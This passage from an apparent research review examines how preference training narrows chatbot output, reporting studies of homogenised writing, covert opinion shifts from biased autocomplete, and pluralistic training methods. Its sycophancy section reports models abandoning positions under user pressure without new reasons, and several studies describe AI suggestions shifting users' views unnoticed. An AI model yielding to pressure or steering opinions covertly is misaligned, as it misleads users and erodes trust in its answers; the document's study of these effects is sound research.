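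All three studies measured models' judgements in artificial tasks. They didn't follow real applicants or defendants, whose outcomes also depend on what the employer or court does with the model's output. They also didn't test whether a different reward model would change the results.

### Whether AI makes writing more alike

Only one of the writing experiments comes close to isolating the effect of preference training. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), people wrote argumentative essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, which was further trained on human feedback. The average overlap between the key points of different people's essays was 0.154 for people writing alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT.

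The small increase with GPT-3 could be due to chance, but the 8% increase with InstructGPT was statistically significant. The two models contributed similar amounts of text, so InstructGPT must have suggested less varied content. But its developers had also trained it on example answers, and the experiment can't separate the effect of those examples from the reward model's.

The experiment with Indian and American writers tested whether AI reduces differences between cultures. The average similarity between an Indian's essay and an American's on the same topic rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it, a small to medium effect (0.44 standard deviations). A simple classifier could tell whether an Indian or an American had written a leave-request email 83% of the time without AI but only 60% with it. Always guessing "India" would have been right about 55% of the time.

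Suggestions moved Indians' essays towards unaided American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, but moved Americans' essays towards unaided Indian ones by only 0.12. This difference is less certain than the overall increase in similarity, because the reported p-values were calculated as if nearly 7,000 pairs of essays were independent, although only 118 people wrote them.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to a small GPT-4o model. Essays by people who used it heavily were neutral 68.9% more often than essays by people without access. Heavy users also said their essays were less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them. Light users' essays resembled those written without AI.

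Access to the AI was randomly assigned, but people chose how much to use it. Those with no firm opinion about money and happiness may have relied on it more, which would also produce more neutral essays. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't would avoid this problem.

The team's second test doesn't have this weakness. They asked three language models to revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The students made small, varied changes, while the models moved the essays in the same direction, towards support for self-driving cars. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models removed 31–56% of the pronouns. One grammar edit changed a claim that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars into a claim that it would be ready once it could introduce them efficiently.

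AI made essays more neutral in this study but made writers seem more extreme in Röttger and colleagues' study, which used a different task. Röttger and colleagues always told the AI what the writer thought, and it made that case more forcefully. People writing about money and happiness could ask for an essay without giving an opinion, and a chatbot's default response to such a request is often balanced. In both cases, the text can misstate how strongly the writer feels. Röttger and colleagues also found that AI assistance made readers' impressions of different writers significantly more alike on 22 of 29 attributes.

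Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Abdulhai and colleagues compared human and AI-written peer reviews of the same 9,000 papers at a large machine learning conference in 2026, using software to detect the AI-written ones. The AI-written reviews had scores a point higher on average and focused less on clarity and significance. Differences in paper quality can't explain this, because the reviews covered the same papers, but lenient or hurried reviewers may be more likely to use AI.

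Two other studies summarize similar findings from earlier research. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) says that controlled studies partly support the claim that AI makes writing more uniform. It cites an analysis of 880,000 texts in which the core content stayed the same while the writing became simpler and more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites a comparison of 2,200 college admissions essays in which each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. It adds that researchers have mostly measured words and ideas and neglected the depth and structure of arguments.

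### Whether AI changes people's opinions

A chatbot could also change what people think. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that argued for one side. The assistant influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

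*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing, some of them with AI suggestions that favoured it. On a five-point scale, the opinions of people who saw these suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those of people who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the AI's arguments as a list had less effect than writing with the suggestions.

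The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had measured people's opinions weeks earlier, so they could confirm that individuals' opinions had changed. Warning people about the bias before they wrote, or telling them afterwards, didn't reduce the shift. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who received AI suggestions considered them "reasonable and balanced".

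AI can influence people who only read its output. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people saw mock search results on publicly debated issues, and an AI summary moved their attitudes, intentions and support for policies towards the summary's stance. In another of Röttger and colleagues' studies, 7,996 readers changed their opinions 1.41 points more, on a 100-point scale, after reading AI-assisted paragraphs than after reading human ones. The paragraphs that AI had distorted most had about twice that effect, while those it had distorted little had no significant advantage over human ones.

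The largest shifts in opinion came from assistants that the researchers had deliberately made one-sided. An ordinary chatbot with a slight slant might do much less. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) mentions a study by Rathje and colleagues in which standard models had no effect on attitudes to four polarised political issues. The experiments measured opinions soon after exposure, and nobody knows whether the shifts last for months, fade, or grow as people use the same assistant every day.

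Even small shifts in opinion could matter if they all go the same way. Mor Naaman, a researcher on the autocomplete studies, told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. But a person whose survey answer moves half a point may not change her vote, and newspapers, friends and rival chatbots may influence her in the opposite direction.

### How agreeing with everyone can hide disagreement

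Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that a chatbot that agrees with each user damages pluralism, even though it doesn't pull people towards one opinion. Suppose 100 people ask whether to move home to care for a parent, and 73 of them already lean towards protecting their careers. A chatbot that supports whatever each person says will advise 73 people to protect their careers and 27 to move home. Its answers match the population's views exactly, so it passes the distributional test from the fourth section, but nobody has read the case for the other side.

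Researchers call this tendency to agree sycophancy, but they measure it in different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists several, from accepting false claims to supporting users' political views or their side of a personal conflict. Agreeing with a false claim is an error whatever the user prefers, but supporting one reasonable view is a problem only if the user would have benefited from hearing another.

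Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest testing how a chatbot responds when a user insists on an opinion without giving new reasons. They score each reply to such pressure as

$$S \times G \times \tilde{R}$$

S is 1 if the reply acknowledges the limits of the perspective it gives, and G is 1 if it names the conflict with other views or the evidence. R̃ is 1 if the chatbot holds its position with a justification or changes it because of a new argument, 0.5 if it changes for mixed reasons, and 0 if it simply gives in. The terms are multiplied, so a 0 on any of them makes the reply's score 0.

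Three independent annotators scored models' replies in 198 two-message conversations written for one study, on topics such as health, money and relationships. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, moved towards the user's opinion 73% of the time, and only 18% of its changes of position were based on a new reason. On a subset of 100 conversations, the older GPT-4o moved towards the user's opinion 81% of the time. The models shifted most often on interpersonal and professional questions, and least often on claims that could be checked against facts.

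The test shows that these two models often yielded to pressure, but its other figures need caution. The user never supplied a new argument, so a change of position could count as principled only if the model came up with one itself. Annotators also recorded doubtful cases as giving in, so the reported rate of giving in is an upper limit, although Vishwarupe and colleagues describe it as a lower one. Claude's average score doesn't match its definition either. Only 11.6% of Claude's second replies acknowledged the limits of their perspective, so the average couldn't exceed 0.116 if every conversation counted, yet the reported average is 0.21.

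Conlon and Schwardmann tested how sycophantic advice affects people's decisions, with 1,500 participants and 30 tasks that included investing, sharing money with a stranger and supporting public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, and a randomly chosen group then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the person's initial leaning than against it. The researchers also surveyed 249 experts, and 82% predicted that the chatbot's advice would drive people with opposite leanings further apart.

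Using the chatbot brought participants' opinions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. A version that the researchers had made more sycophantic had a smaller effect but didn't push them apart. This is probably because even a flattering chatbot gives people useful information and some counterarguments, and because regular users allow for the flattery. Participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful, so developers may have little reason to make their products much more agreeable than they already are.

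These results are good evidence against the fear that ordinary chatbots trap people in their existing opinions, but they are less reassuring about whether chatbots make people's answers more alike. On factual tasks, AI advice made answers more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations, so some of the convergence was an improvement. But people converged about as much on subjective tasks, such as deciding how much money to give away, where no answer is correct. They became more confident in their choices, but the experiment doesn't show whether they chose better by their own standards or adopted the chatbot's.

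### When narrowed output becomes training data

A narrowed chatbot could also narrow its successors. People publish text they have written with it, and developers collect that text to pretrain the next model. Developers may also use the chatbot to write or judge candidate answers, as the first section described. If the chatbot has changed annotators' opinions, their next choices will reflect the change.

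Abdulhai and colleagues cite research on how such loops can produce cultural "lock-in", where models' outputs reinforce their own tendencies over time. To calculate when this would happen, suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, and the first model learns from text that people wrote in those proportions. Developers train each chatbot against a reward model with β at 0.1, so each one gives B only about 1% of the time. For each later model, half the training text on this topic comes from the previous chatbot.

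In the middle column below, people keep writing as they did before. In the last, each new chatbot also moves people's own writing a tenth of the way towards its answers:

| Model | B's share of the training text if people don't change | B's share if people move towards the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 40% |
| Second | 21% | 19% |
| Third | 20% | 16% |
| Tenth | 20% | 8% |

The loss continues if AI has a lasting effect on what people write without it, so that is the main question. Otherwise the loss stops almost at once, because people's own writing keeps putting B back into the data. The proportions in this calculation are invented, and developers could slow the loop by filtering out AI text or collecting more text from people.

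Short experiments suggest that people take on an AI's judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. However, judging faces is very different from weighing moral views, and a laboratory session can't reproduce years of training one model on text from another.

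### Alternatives, shared facts and other causes

Switching to another chatbot may not help people escape a slant, because the alternatives may share it. Jiang and colleagues found that different models often give similar answers, although part of the similarity comes from answering the same question. In Röttger and colleagues' study, the Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT models never distorted readers' impressions in significantly opposite directions. Conlon and Schwardmann compared their chatbot with 102 other models from 17 companies and found that its sycophancy was about average. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that several assistants with different roles might show writers a wider range of ideas, but might also distract them.

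Users can also get other views from one chatbot by asking for them. Zhang and colleagues got a much wider range of values from a single model this way. But someone who thinks a one-sided suggestion is balanced, as most people in the autocomplete experiments did, has no reason to ask. The chatbot may also present one opinion in several wordings as if it were several opinions. Nie and colleagues found that language models tend to overcount the viewpoints in a passage, which makes this mistake more likely.

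Similar answers are often good. Everyone who asks about the safe dose of a medicine should get the same reply. AI assistance can also reduce inequality between writers. In Röttger and colleagues' study, it made the least confident-sounding writers seem 18 points more confident, compared with less than 3 points for those who already sounded confident. A loss of variety is harmful only where people had good reasons to differ, so studies that count every increase in similarity as harm overstate the problem.

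The most serious objection is that few of these effects can be traced to a reward model. Prejudice against a dialect may come from pretraining, and bland essays may come from example answers or from an instruction to be balanced. In most of the experiments on opinion change, the researchers created the slant themselves. The InstructGPT comparison and Röttger and colleagues' selection experiment come closest to showing that preference training or a reward model was responsible, but neither measured whether people with minority preferences lost more than others.

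## Training methods that keep disagreement

Developers can make the single score carry more information, fit several scores, let the chatbot's policy depend on the user, or train the chatbot to present several views in one reply. Soft Preference Learning, described in the third section, instead keeps the ordinary score and changes how strongly training optimizes for it, so a developer could combine it with most of the methods below.

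### A better single score

Ideally, the gap between two scores would reflect how strongly people agree, but most datasets contain only one vote per pair. Padmakumar and colleagues therefore had a language model, Llama 3 70B, vote ten times on each training pair, with enough randomness for the votes to differ. If v of the ten votes go to one answer, the pair's margin is

$$m = \frac{|v-5|}{5}$$

A 10–0 vote gives a margin of 1, an 8–2 vote gives 0.6 and a tie gives 0. The margin then enters the usual training loss:

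$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log\left(1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) - m)}\right)$$

The answer the annotator chose must now lead by m more points to reach the same loss, so training pushes the scores further apart on pairs where the synthetic votes agree.

On the 106 test pairs with several correct answers, the correlation with estimated human votes rose from 0.572 to 0.626, and the average error fell from 26 to 23 percentage points. Results on prompts with one correct answer barely changed. The correlation rose most on PRISM, from 0.472 to 0.658, but fell slightly on two of the six datasets.

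These gains could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval around 0.572 alone runs from about 0.43 to 0.69. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the margin, because the baseline was the released Open Assistant model, while Padmakumar and colleagues trained the new model themselves and tuned its learning rate.

Another weakness of the formula is that it uses the size of the synthetic majority but ignores its direction. If all ten synthetic votes go to B and the one human annotator chose A, the margin is still 1, and training pushes harder to increase A's lead. The ten votes are also random samples from one model, which are a poor substitute for the votes of ten people. Padmakumar and colleagues present the method as a workaround for developers who can't afford more human votes, and acknowledge that evidence on whether language models can imitate human disagreement is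 mixed.

Developers who have many human votes per pair should train on them directly, without adding a margin. If 73% of voters prefer response A and 27% prefer response B, adding a margin of 0.46, the difference between the two shares, would raise the predicted share for A from the correct 73% to 78%.

Another approach is to predict a distribution of scores for each answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. An ordinary reward model learns to score that information low, which helps most users a little but hurts poorer students a lot. Siththaranjan and colleagues call the user's income hidden context because it affects people's choices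 but is not an input to the reward model. A distribution could reveal the problem, since an answer that some people need and others find useless should have a wide spread of scores.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on HH-RLHF, where some comparisons reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. Their model detected the conflict without being told which comparisons were which. When they penalised answers with a wide spread, the reward model preferred far fewer of the harmful answers that jailbreaks produce. (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a chatbot's safety training.)

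However, comparisons alone don't fully determine the spread. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study models that give each answer a mean score μ and a standard deviation s. With Φ as the cumulative normal curve, the predicted share of people who prefer A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

If answer A leads answer B by 1 point and both scores have a spread of 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 76%. The prediction is the same if A leads by 2 points and both spreads are 2. The developer could compare spreads across prompts if all prompts shared the same scale, but people only compare answers to the same prompt, so the scale can differ between prompts. The developer therefore can't tell which prompts divide people more.

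Fang and colleagues fix the units by labelling whether each answer's quality exceeds a low and a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and two answers are each judged above 1 half the time. If 84% of judgements put the first above 0 and 69% put the second above 0, both have a mean of 1, but the spread is 1 for the first and 2 for the second.

In the experiments, the labels came from another reward model or from a DeepSeek-V4 model acting as judge. One reward model trained on MultiPref with these labels scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary reward model and 73.2% for one that predicted a spread without the labels. On another benchmark, PPE-P, it scored 58.2%, slightly below the ordinary model's 59.3%. Only the new models received the additional labels, so the gain on RewardBench may come more from the judge's quality information than from a better estimate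 of disagreement.

Predicting disagreement doesn't protect a minority if the developer then penalises answers that people disagree about. Fang and colleagues found that choosing answers by a low quantile of their predicted scores gave better results than choosing by the mean, as judged by another reward model. Suppose a noncommittal answer has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.2, while an answer that divides people has a mean of 0.8 and a spread of 1. Choosing by the lower quartile would favour the noncommittal answer, which scores 0.37, over the divisive one, which scores 0.13. Avoiding divisive answers makes sense for jailbreaks, but it would remove the information about the Pell Grant. A developer could instead present several views or ask the user a question when the spread is wide.

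### Several scores

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit a separate reward model to each group of annotators. The developer doesn't have to define the groups. An algorithm called expectation–maximisation alternates between estimating which reward model best explains each set of choices and refitting the reward models to the choices assigned to them. Training then favours whichever group the policy currently serves worst:

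$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{k}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_k(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

To show why this could help, Chakraborty and colleagues used film reviews to create a majority who wanted positive text and a minority who wanted short text. Neither group cared about the other's preference. Ordinary RLHF produced text that was very positive but not short, even though a review can easily be both. Chakraborty and colleagues report that their method outperformed existing ones on two language models, GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B. They also proved that a group loses at least a certain amount under a single reward model, and that this minimum rises as the group gets smaller and its preferences more distinctive.

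The max-min rule lowers the average benefit more when people want incompatible things. If 73% of people get a benefit of 1 from answer A and 0 from answer B, and the other 27% get the reverse, always giving A produces an average benefit of 0.73. Max-min training gives each answer half the time, which lowers the average to 0.50. The split would be the same if only 1% of people preferred B, because the rule ignores group size.

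Max-min also depends on how high one group's scores are relative to another's, which preference data don't determine. If a developer adds ten points to all the scores of the group that prefers B, that group's predicted preferences stay the same, but the other group always looks worse off, and the policy gives only A. The developer therefore has to choose a common zero, such as each group's average score for the starting model's answers, and this choice affects who benefits. *MPO* (2025) adds that competing objectives make training unstable and that fitting several reward models takes a lot of computation.

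Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, do without groups, because people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree. Their method needs only the share of annotators who preferred each answer, without any record of who they were. It fits a small ensemble of reward models r_j with weights α_j that add up to 1, and lets them vote:

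$$\hat p(A \succ B) = \sum_{j} \alpha_j\, \mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,A) > r_j(x,B)\big]$$

The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if these votes match the population's. On the question about the ageing mother, reward models with a combined weight of 73% should score A higher. The developer can then train one policy against each reward model. After that, the developer can show users all the policies' answers, let them choose a policy, or pick one at random according to the weights.

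Halpern and colleagues proved that keeping the average squared error below ε takes a number of reward models proportional to 1/ε, regardless of population size. Finding a perfect match is computationally intractable in general, so they built the ensemble one reward model at a time, fitting each to the remaining error. They tested this on four datasets, one of which used votes derived from models' scores rather than from human annotators. In many cases, two to four reward models matched the votes better than any single one, and the gains tapered off at around six.

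That comparison overstates the ensemble's advantage because it treats a single reward model as if it always predicted a unanimous vote. On a 73–27 split, such a prediction has a squared error of at least 0.27², or about 0.07, but an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict the 73% exactly. An ensemble's advantage is that it can produce several distinct policies, and the reward models in these ensembles ranked answers differently.

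However, the policies may not match any real group of people. Suppose 27% of people want B for the question about the mother, and 27% want a religious reply to someone who is grieving. One reward model with a weight of 27% could favour both, or two reward models with that weight could favour one each. Both ensembles match the votes on every pair, so it is impossible to tell from the data which is right. A user who picks a policy because it gives weight to family duty might get religious condolences that she doesn't want. Avoiding this requires records that link each person's choices, such as those in Community Alignment.

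### Policies that depend on the user

A personalised reward model scores an answer for a particular user, so the same answer can get a high score for one person and a low score for another. Because few users provide enough choices to fit a whole reward model, these methods usually share most of what they learn. Brodkey and colleagues describe earlier work that groups similar users together or gives people different weights on common objectives. In the simplest version, user u's score is

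$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_k w_{u,k}\, r_k(x,y)$$

The reward functions r_k are the same for everyone. Only the weights w_{u,k} are personal, so the system needs to learn just a few numbers about each user. The method fails for people whose preferences don't match any weighted combination of the shared functions.

Personalisation also has to predict preferences accurately to satisfy more people overall than a single answer would. If 73% of people want A, a chatbot that always gives A is right for 73% of them. One that predicts each user's preference correctly 70% of the time is right for fewer people, although it may be much better for those who want B. Ma and colleagues' experiments, described in the fifth section, showed that preferences are hard to predict from past behaviour.

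The easiest method is to describe the user in the prompt and leave the reward model unchanged. Yang tested three kinds of description on OpinionQA: a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a survey question about the person's background with its answer. The effects were statistically significant but very small (0.086, 0.148 and 0.064), and most reward models matched a group's opinions better without the description. On a stereotype test, the descriptions made two reward models more likely to favour stereotyped text and one less likely.

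The reward models in that test are now old, but a demographic label is also a weak clue to what someone wants. Asking users what they want from an answer looks more promising than telling the reward model their demographic group, because the newer reward models that Ma and colleagues tested made good use of information about what users wanted.

Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), a 2026 method by Brodkey and colleagues, instead trains a policy that uses group membership from the start. It takes a list of groups that may overlap, such as women and people with children, and keeps a probability distribution over a fixed set of answers for each group. Someone who belongs to several groups gets a weighted average of those groups' distributions. Each participant makes one comparison, and the method shifts probability towards the winning answer in all of that person's groups. It also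 gives more weight to group distributions that would have done better than the average.

Brodkey and colleagues proved that, with enough data, no fixed mix of answers can beat the learned policy by much in any listed group's votes. Adding groups to the list requires little extra data, but small groups need a lot of it. The developer needs 50 times as many participants to give a group that makes up 1% of the population the same guarantee as one that makes up half.

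The method's main test used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and six overlapping groups, including everyone together. The researchers turned each training participant's ratings into a single comparison, then used other people's ratings to measure how much each policy benefited each group. The table shows distortion in the worst-served group, where 1 means that the policy did as well as the best fixed mix for that group:

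| Policy | Coffee ratings | Language model's ratings of written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Group-blind method (Nash learning) | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal mix of all options, with no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee experiment, the groupwise method gave the worst-served group about 93% of the benefit it could have had, compared with about 78% for the group-blind method. But serving all four coffees equally often achieved about 89%. The equal mix did much worse in the other experiment, where a language model playing different people rated six answers to why the sky is blue, two of which were wrong.

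GLHF's proven guarantee was too weak to be of much use in the coffee experiment. With about 3,000 comparisons, it still allows some other mix to beat the learned policy by 0.84 in a vote of the whole population, where 1 would be a unanimous win. The guarantee is even weaker for the smaller groups, so the evidence that the method works comes from the measured results. The researchers also chose the coffee groups by judgement after seeing some of the data. The main limitation is that GLHF learns to choose among a few fixed answers to one question, while a chatbot has to write new answers to new questions.

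### Replies that set out several views

A chatbot can also keep disagreement by presenting it, which avoids having to know anything about the user. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* trains a chatbot to do this without being asked. The training data pair each situation with at least five views on it. The model lists the views it can think of, then summarises them for the user. Another model compares the list with the reference views and matches each listed view to at most one of them. The reward is

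$$R = \alpha_{\text{cov}}\cdot\frac{\text{reference views matched}}{\text{all reference views}} + \alpha_{\text{uniq}}\cdot\frac{\text{distinct views listed}}{\text{all views listed}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

Coverage counts five times as much as distinctness, and the format term adds at most 0.2. Fu and colleagues found that both main terms were needed. Without the distinctness term, a small model wrote longer and longer replies to raise its coverage. When they weighted the two terms equally, the model's coverage score on prompts with five reference views fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

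They tested the trained models on held-out situations from the same dataset and on an adjusted version of OvertonBench:

| Model | Coverage score on the same dataset (out of 100) | OvertonBench (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, after the new training | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training clearly improved the small model on both tests. The model overtook GPT-5.4 on the dataset it was trained on, but not on OvertonBench, so part of the gain seems to come from learning what that dataset's lists look like. A language model wrote those lists and people reviewed them. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the lists may favour the values of majority groups.

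The reward also doesn't penalize made-up views. A reply that covers every reference view gets the same coverage and distinctness rewards if it also adds ten distinct opinions that nobody holds. The validity measure from the fourth section would detect this, and a developer could add it to the reward. Even if the list is accurate, the woman deciding whether to care for her mother might find five perspectives less useful than one thoughtful answer that starts from her own values.

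### Whether every preference should count

All of these methods could represent harmful preferences as faithfully as harmless ones. Max-min training gives a group that wants abuse the same priority as any other group, and a calibrated ensemble weights a cruel opinion by its share of the votes. Halpern and colleagues show that an ensemble can drop outlying reward models with some loss of calibration. But they define an outlier by how often it disagrees with the population, which measures how unusual a view is rather than how harmful it is.

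In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that developers should set a floor of fixed standards before allowing any pluralism. They say a chatbot should be as competent as possible while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Above that floor, it should adapt its language and assumptions to the user and respect differences, such as individualism versus collectivism, where no outside evidence shows that one side is right. They count advice as incompetent if it ignores a culture's reliance on family in old age.

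Kazeev and Phan mainly argue that people's choices between answers often conflict with what the same people say they want. Users say they value accuracy and honesty but reward chatbots for agreeing with them. Some widely held preferences are also harmful. Kazeev and Phan cite a UNICEF estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide believe a child needs physical punishment to be raised properly, and surveys in which many people treat bribery or personal connections as a normal way to get things done. They argue that a chatbot that adapts to such practices would help sustain them.

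One objection is that the floor reflects a particular culture, mainly that of the Western Enlightenment. Kazeev and Phan accept that any defence of it comes from some tradition, but reply that each of its standards can be tested against something other than popularity: accuracy against facts, competence against results, honesty against the model's own beliefs, and lawfulness against predictable rules. Another objection is that the public should decide. They answer that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, and that ordinary RLHF isn't democratic either, because it follows whichever annotators the developer paid. They also want developers to publish the floor, explain it and let affected communities challenge it.

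These replies are stronger for bribery than for physical punishment. By Kazeev and Phan's own count, hitting a child at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, so requiring advice to be lawful wouldn't exclude advice on how to do it in those places. An accurate chatbot must report the evidence of harm, but it doesn't have to condemn the practice. Whether advice is competent depends on which results matter, and Kazeev and Phan accept that people can legitimately disagree about this. Excluding advice on how to hit a child therefore requires someone to choose a further moral standard, such as children's rights.

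Supporters of pluralism mostly agree that some limits are needed. Kazeev and Phan note that Sorensen and colleagues already exclude hateful and unreasonable responses. The remaining dispute is about how prominent the limits should be and who should set them.

Others reject preference matching. According to Kazeev and Phan, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI should follow standards negotiated by everyone with a stake in it. On this view, preferences are the wrong target, however faithfully they are counted. Kazeev and Phan reply that negotiators with harmful values might write those values into the standards. The floor they propose carries the same risk if people with harmful values write it.

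Padmakumar and colleagues give a more practical reason to keep working on preferences. Annotators find it far easier to choose between two answers than to describe an ideal one, and the method has worked well enough that developers are likely to keep using it. Negotiated standards also leave many acceptable answers to most questions, so developers still need some way to choose among them, and preferences seem well suited to that narrower job.

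### What personalisation can cost

Even when a preference harms nobody, adapting to it by group can stereotype people. Suppose that 60% of a religious community wants B and 40% wants A. If a developer trains a separate policy for the community in the ordinary way, with β at 0.1 and a starting model that favors neither answer, its members get B about 98% of the time. The 40% who want A are then neglected within their own group, and they get the wrong answer because of their religion. Halpern and colleagues also point to evidence that language models told to adopt a group's viewpoint often give stereotyped responses, as Occhipinti and colleagues found for simulated raters. Letting users override the group's default would help, provided they know the default exists.

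These methods can also put privacy at risk. GLHF requires each person's group memberships both in training and whenever they use the chatbot. A system that learns from past choices doesn't need this information, but if it learns that a user likes answers based on scripture, it has in effect recorded a guess about her religion. That record could harm her if an employer or a government obtained it. A calibrated ensemble avoids most of this risk, since it needs no identities for training and users can pick a policy without explaining why. A developer can also store a preference about answers, such as "start from family obligations", without storing the trait that might explain it.

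Personalisation may also isolate people from other views. Halpern and colleagues give this as one reason to keep their ensembles small, so that users share a few broad perspectives instead of each having their own. It is unclear how serious this risk is. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, even a chatbot made to flatter its users didn't push people with opposite leanings further apart. But it adapted to what they said in a single conversation, not to years of recorded preferences. A developer could limit the risk by personalising what an answer emphasises while keeping the main considerations in it. A user who puts family first would then get an answer that starts with what she owes her mother but still covers what she could lose by leaving her job.

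## How to design a study of the social effects

To learn whether any of these methods helps the people an ordinary reward model neglects, a researcher has to follow those people's preferences through to their use of the chatbot, and most studies stop earlier. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two levels of evidence. Base-level evaluation measures properties of the model itself, such as how often it gives a stereotyped answer. People- and society-level evaluation measures what happens once people use the model, such as a loss of trust or a rise in inequality, and it is needed to link stereotyped answers to discrimination.

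A full study has six steps:

| Step | What the result can establish |
|---|---|
| State the harm and who bears it | Which findings would count for or against the claim |
| Name the reference population | Whom the findings apply to |
| Collect several judgements per item from each group | Whether the groups want different answers |
| Compare the reward model with those judgements | Whether its scores misstate what a group wants |
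| Train or select a policy with the reward model | Whether the scores change what the chatbot writes |
| Give that policy to real users | Whether the change affects people |

Only the last step goes beyond the base level. A study can stop sooner, provided its claims stop there too.

### Defining the harm

A testable claim specifies a group, an outcome and a comparison. An example is that religious people who ask a chatbot about caring for a parent find its advice less useful than advice from the same chatbot trained with a different reward model. The claim "The reward model is biased against religious people" can't be tested as stated because it doesn't specify an outcome.

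Reuel and colleagues also distinguish evaluation from assessment. In an evaluation, researchers fix the criteria in advance, as in a standardised test. In an assessment, they leave room for unexpected findings, as in an essay exam. A study can use both, starting with open interviews to learn what people object to and then using a fixed test to measure how common the problem is.

Researchers can define some harms alone, such as a wrong dose of medicine. Members of the affected community should help define harms that depend on how people experience an answer, such as an answer that demeans them or leaves out a consideration they find essential. They should join before anyone writes the prompts and candidate answers, because researchers can't detect a harm that those materials don't cover. Researchers' own backgrounds make the community's involvement more important. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues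 (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, found that 67% of the 1,898 papers at NeurIPS 2020, a large machine learning conference, had a North American affiliation, while only three papers had an African one.

A few representatives may not speak for their whole community, so the survey should check how many members share the representatives' concern. Wu and Bodhwani recommend recording who proposed each viewpoint, who endorsed it and where they disagreed.

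When people share a minority preference but don't belong to the same social group, a researcher has no community to consult. She can find them by running a pilot survey and inviting those who chose the answer that reflects the preference. She should then test them on new prompts, because some will have chosen that answer by mistake, and counting them would make the preference look more common than it is.

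The main survey should also include questions on which the groups agree. If a reward model predicts a difference there, it has probably learned a stereotype.

### A worked case

Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people to choose between answers A and B to the question about the ageing mother. A minority group makes up 10% of the population and 100 of the respondents. In that group 80% prefer B, while 70% of the other 900 people prefer A. Overall support for A is

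$$0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.65$$

A reward model fitted to these votes puts A about 0.62 points ahead, which is correct for the population. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, training makes A (0.65/0.35)¹⁰, or about 490, times as likely as B. The chatbot then gives A about 99.8% of the time. The last three columns show the share of people who get the answer they prefer:

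| Policy | Gives A | Larger group | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Trained with β = 0.1 | 99.8% | 70% | 20% | 65% |
| Trained with β = 1 | 65% | 56% | 41% | 55% |
| A for the larger group, B for the minority | 90% | 70% | 80% | 71% |

Training with β at 0.1 helps the larger group by 20 percentage points and hurts the minority by 30. The last row shows that splitting the answers by group can serve the minority better without hurting the larger group, although it gives 20 members of the minority the wrong answer because of their group. Of the 350 people who want B, 270 are in the larger group, and the split doesn't help them.

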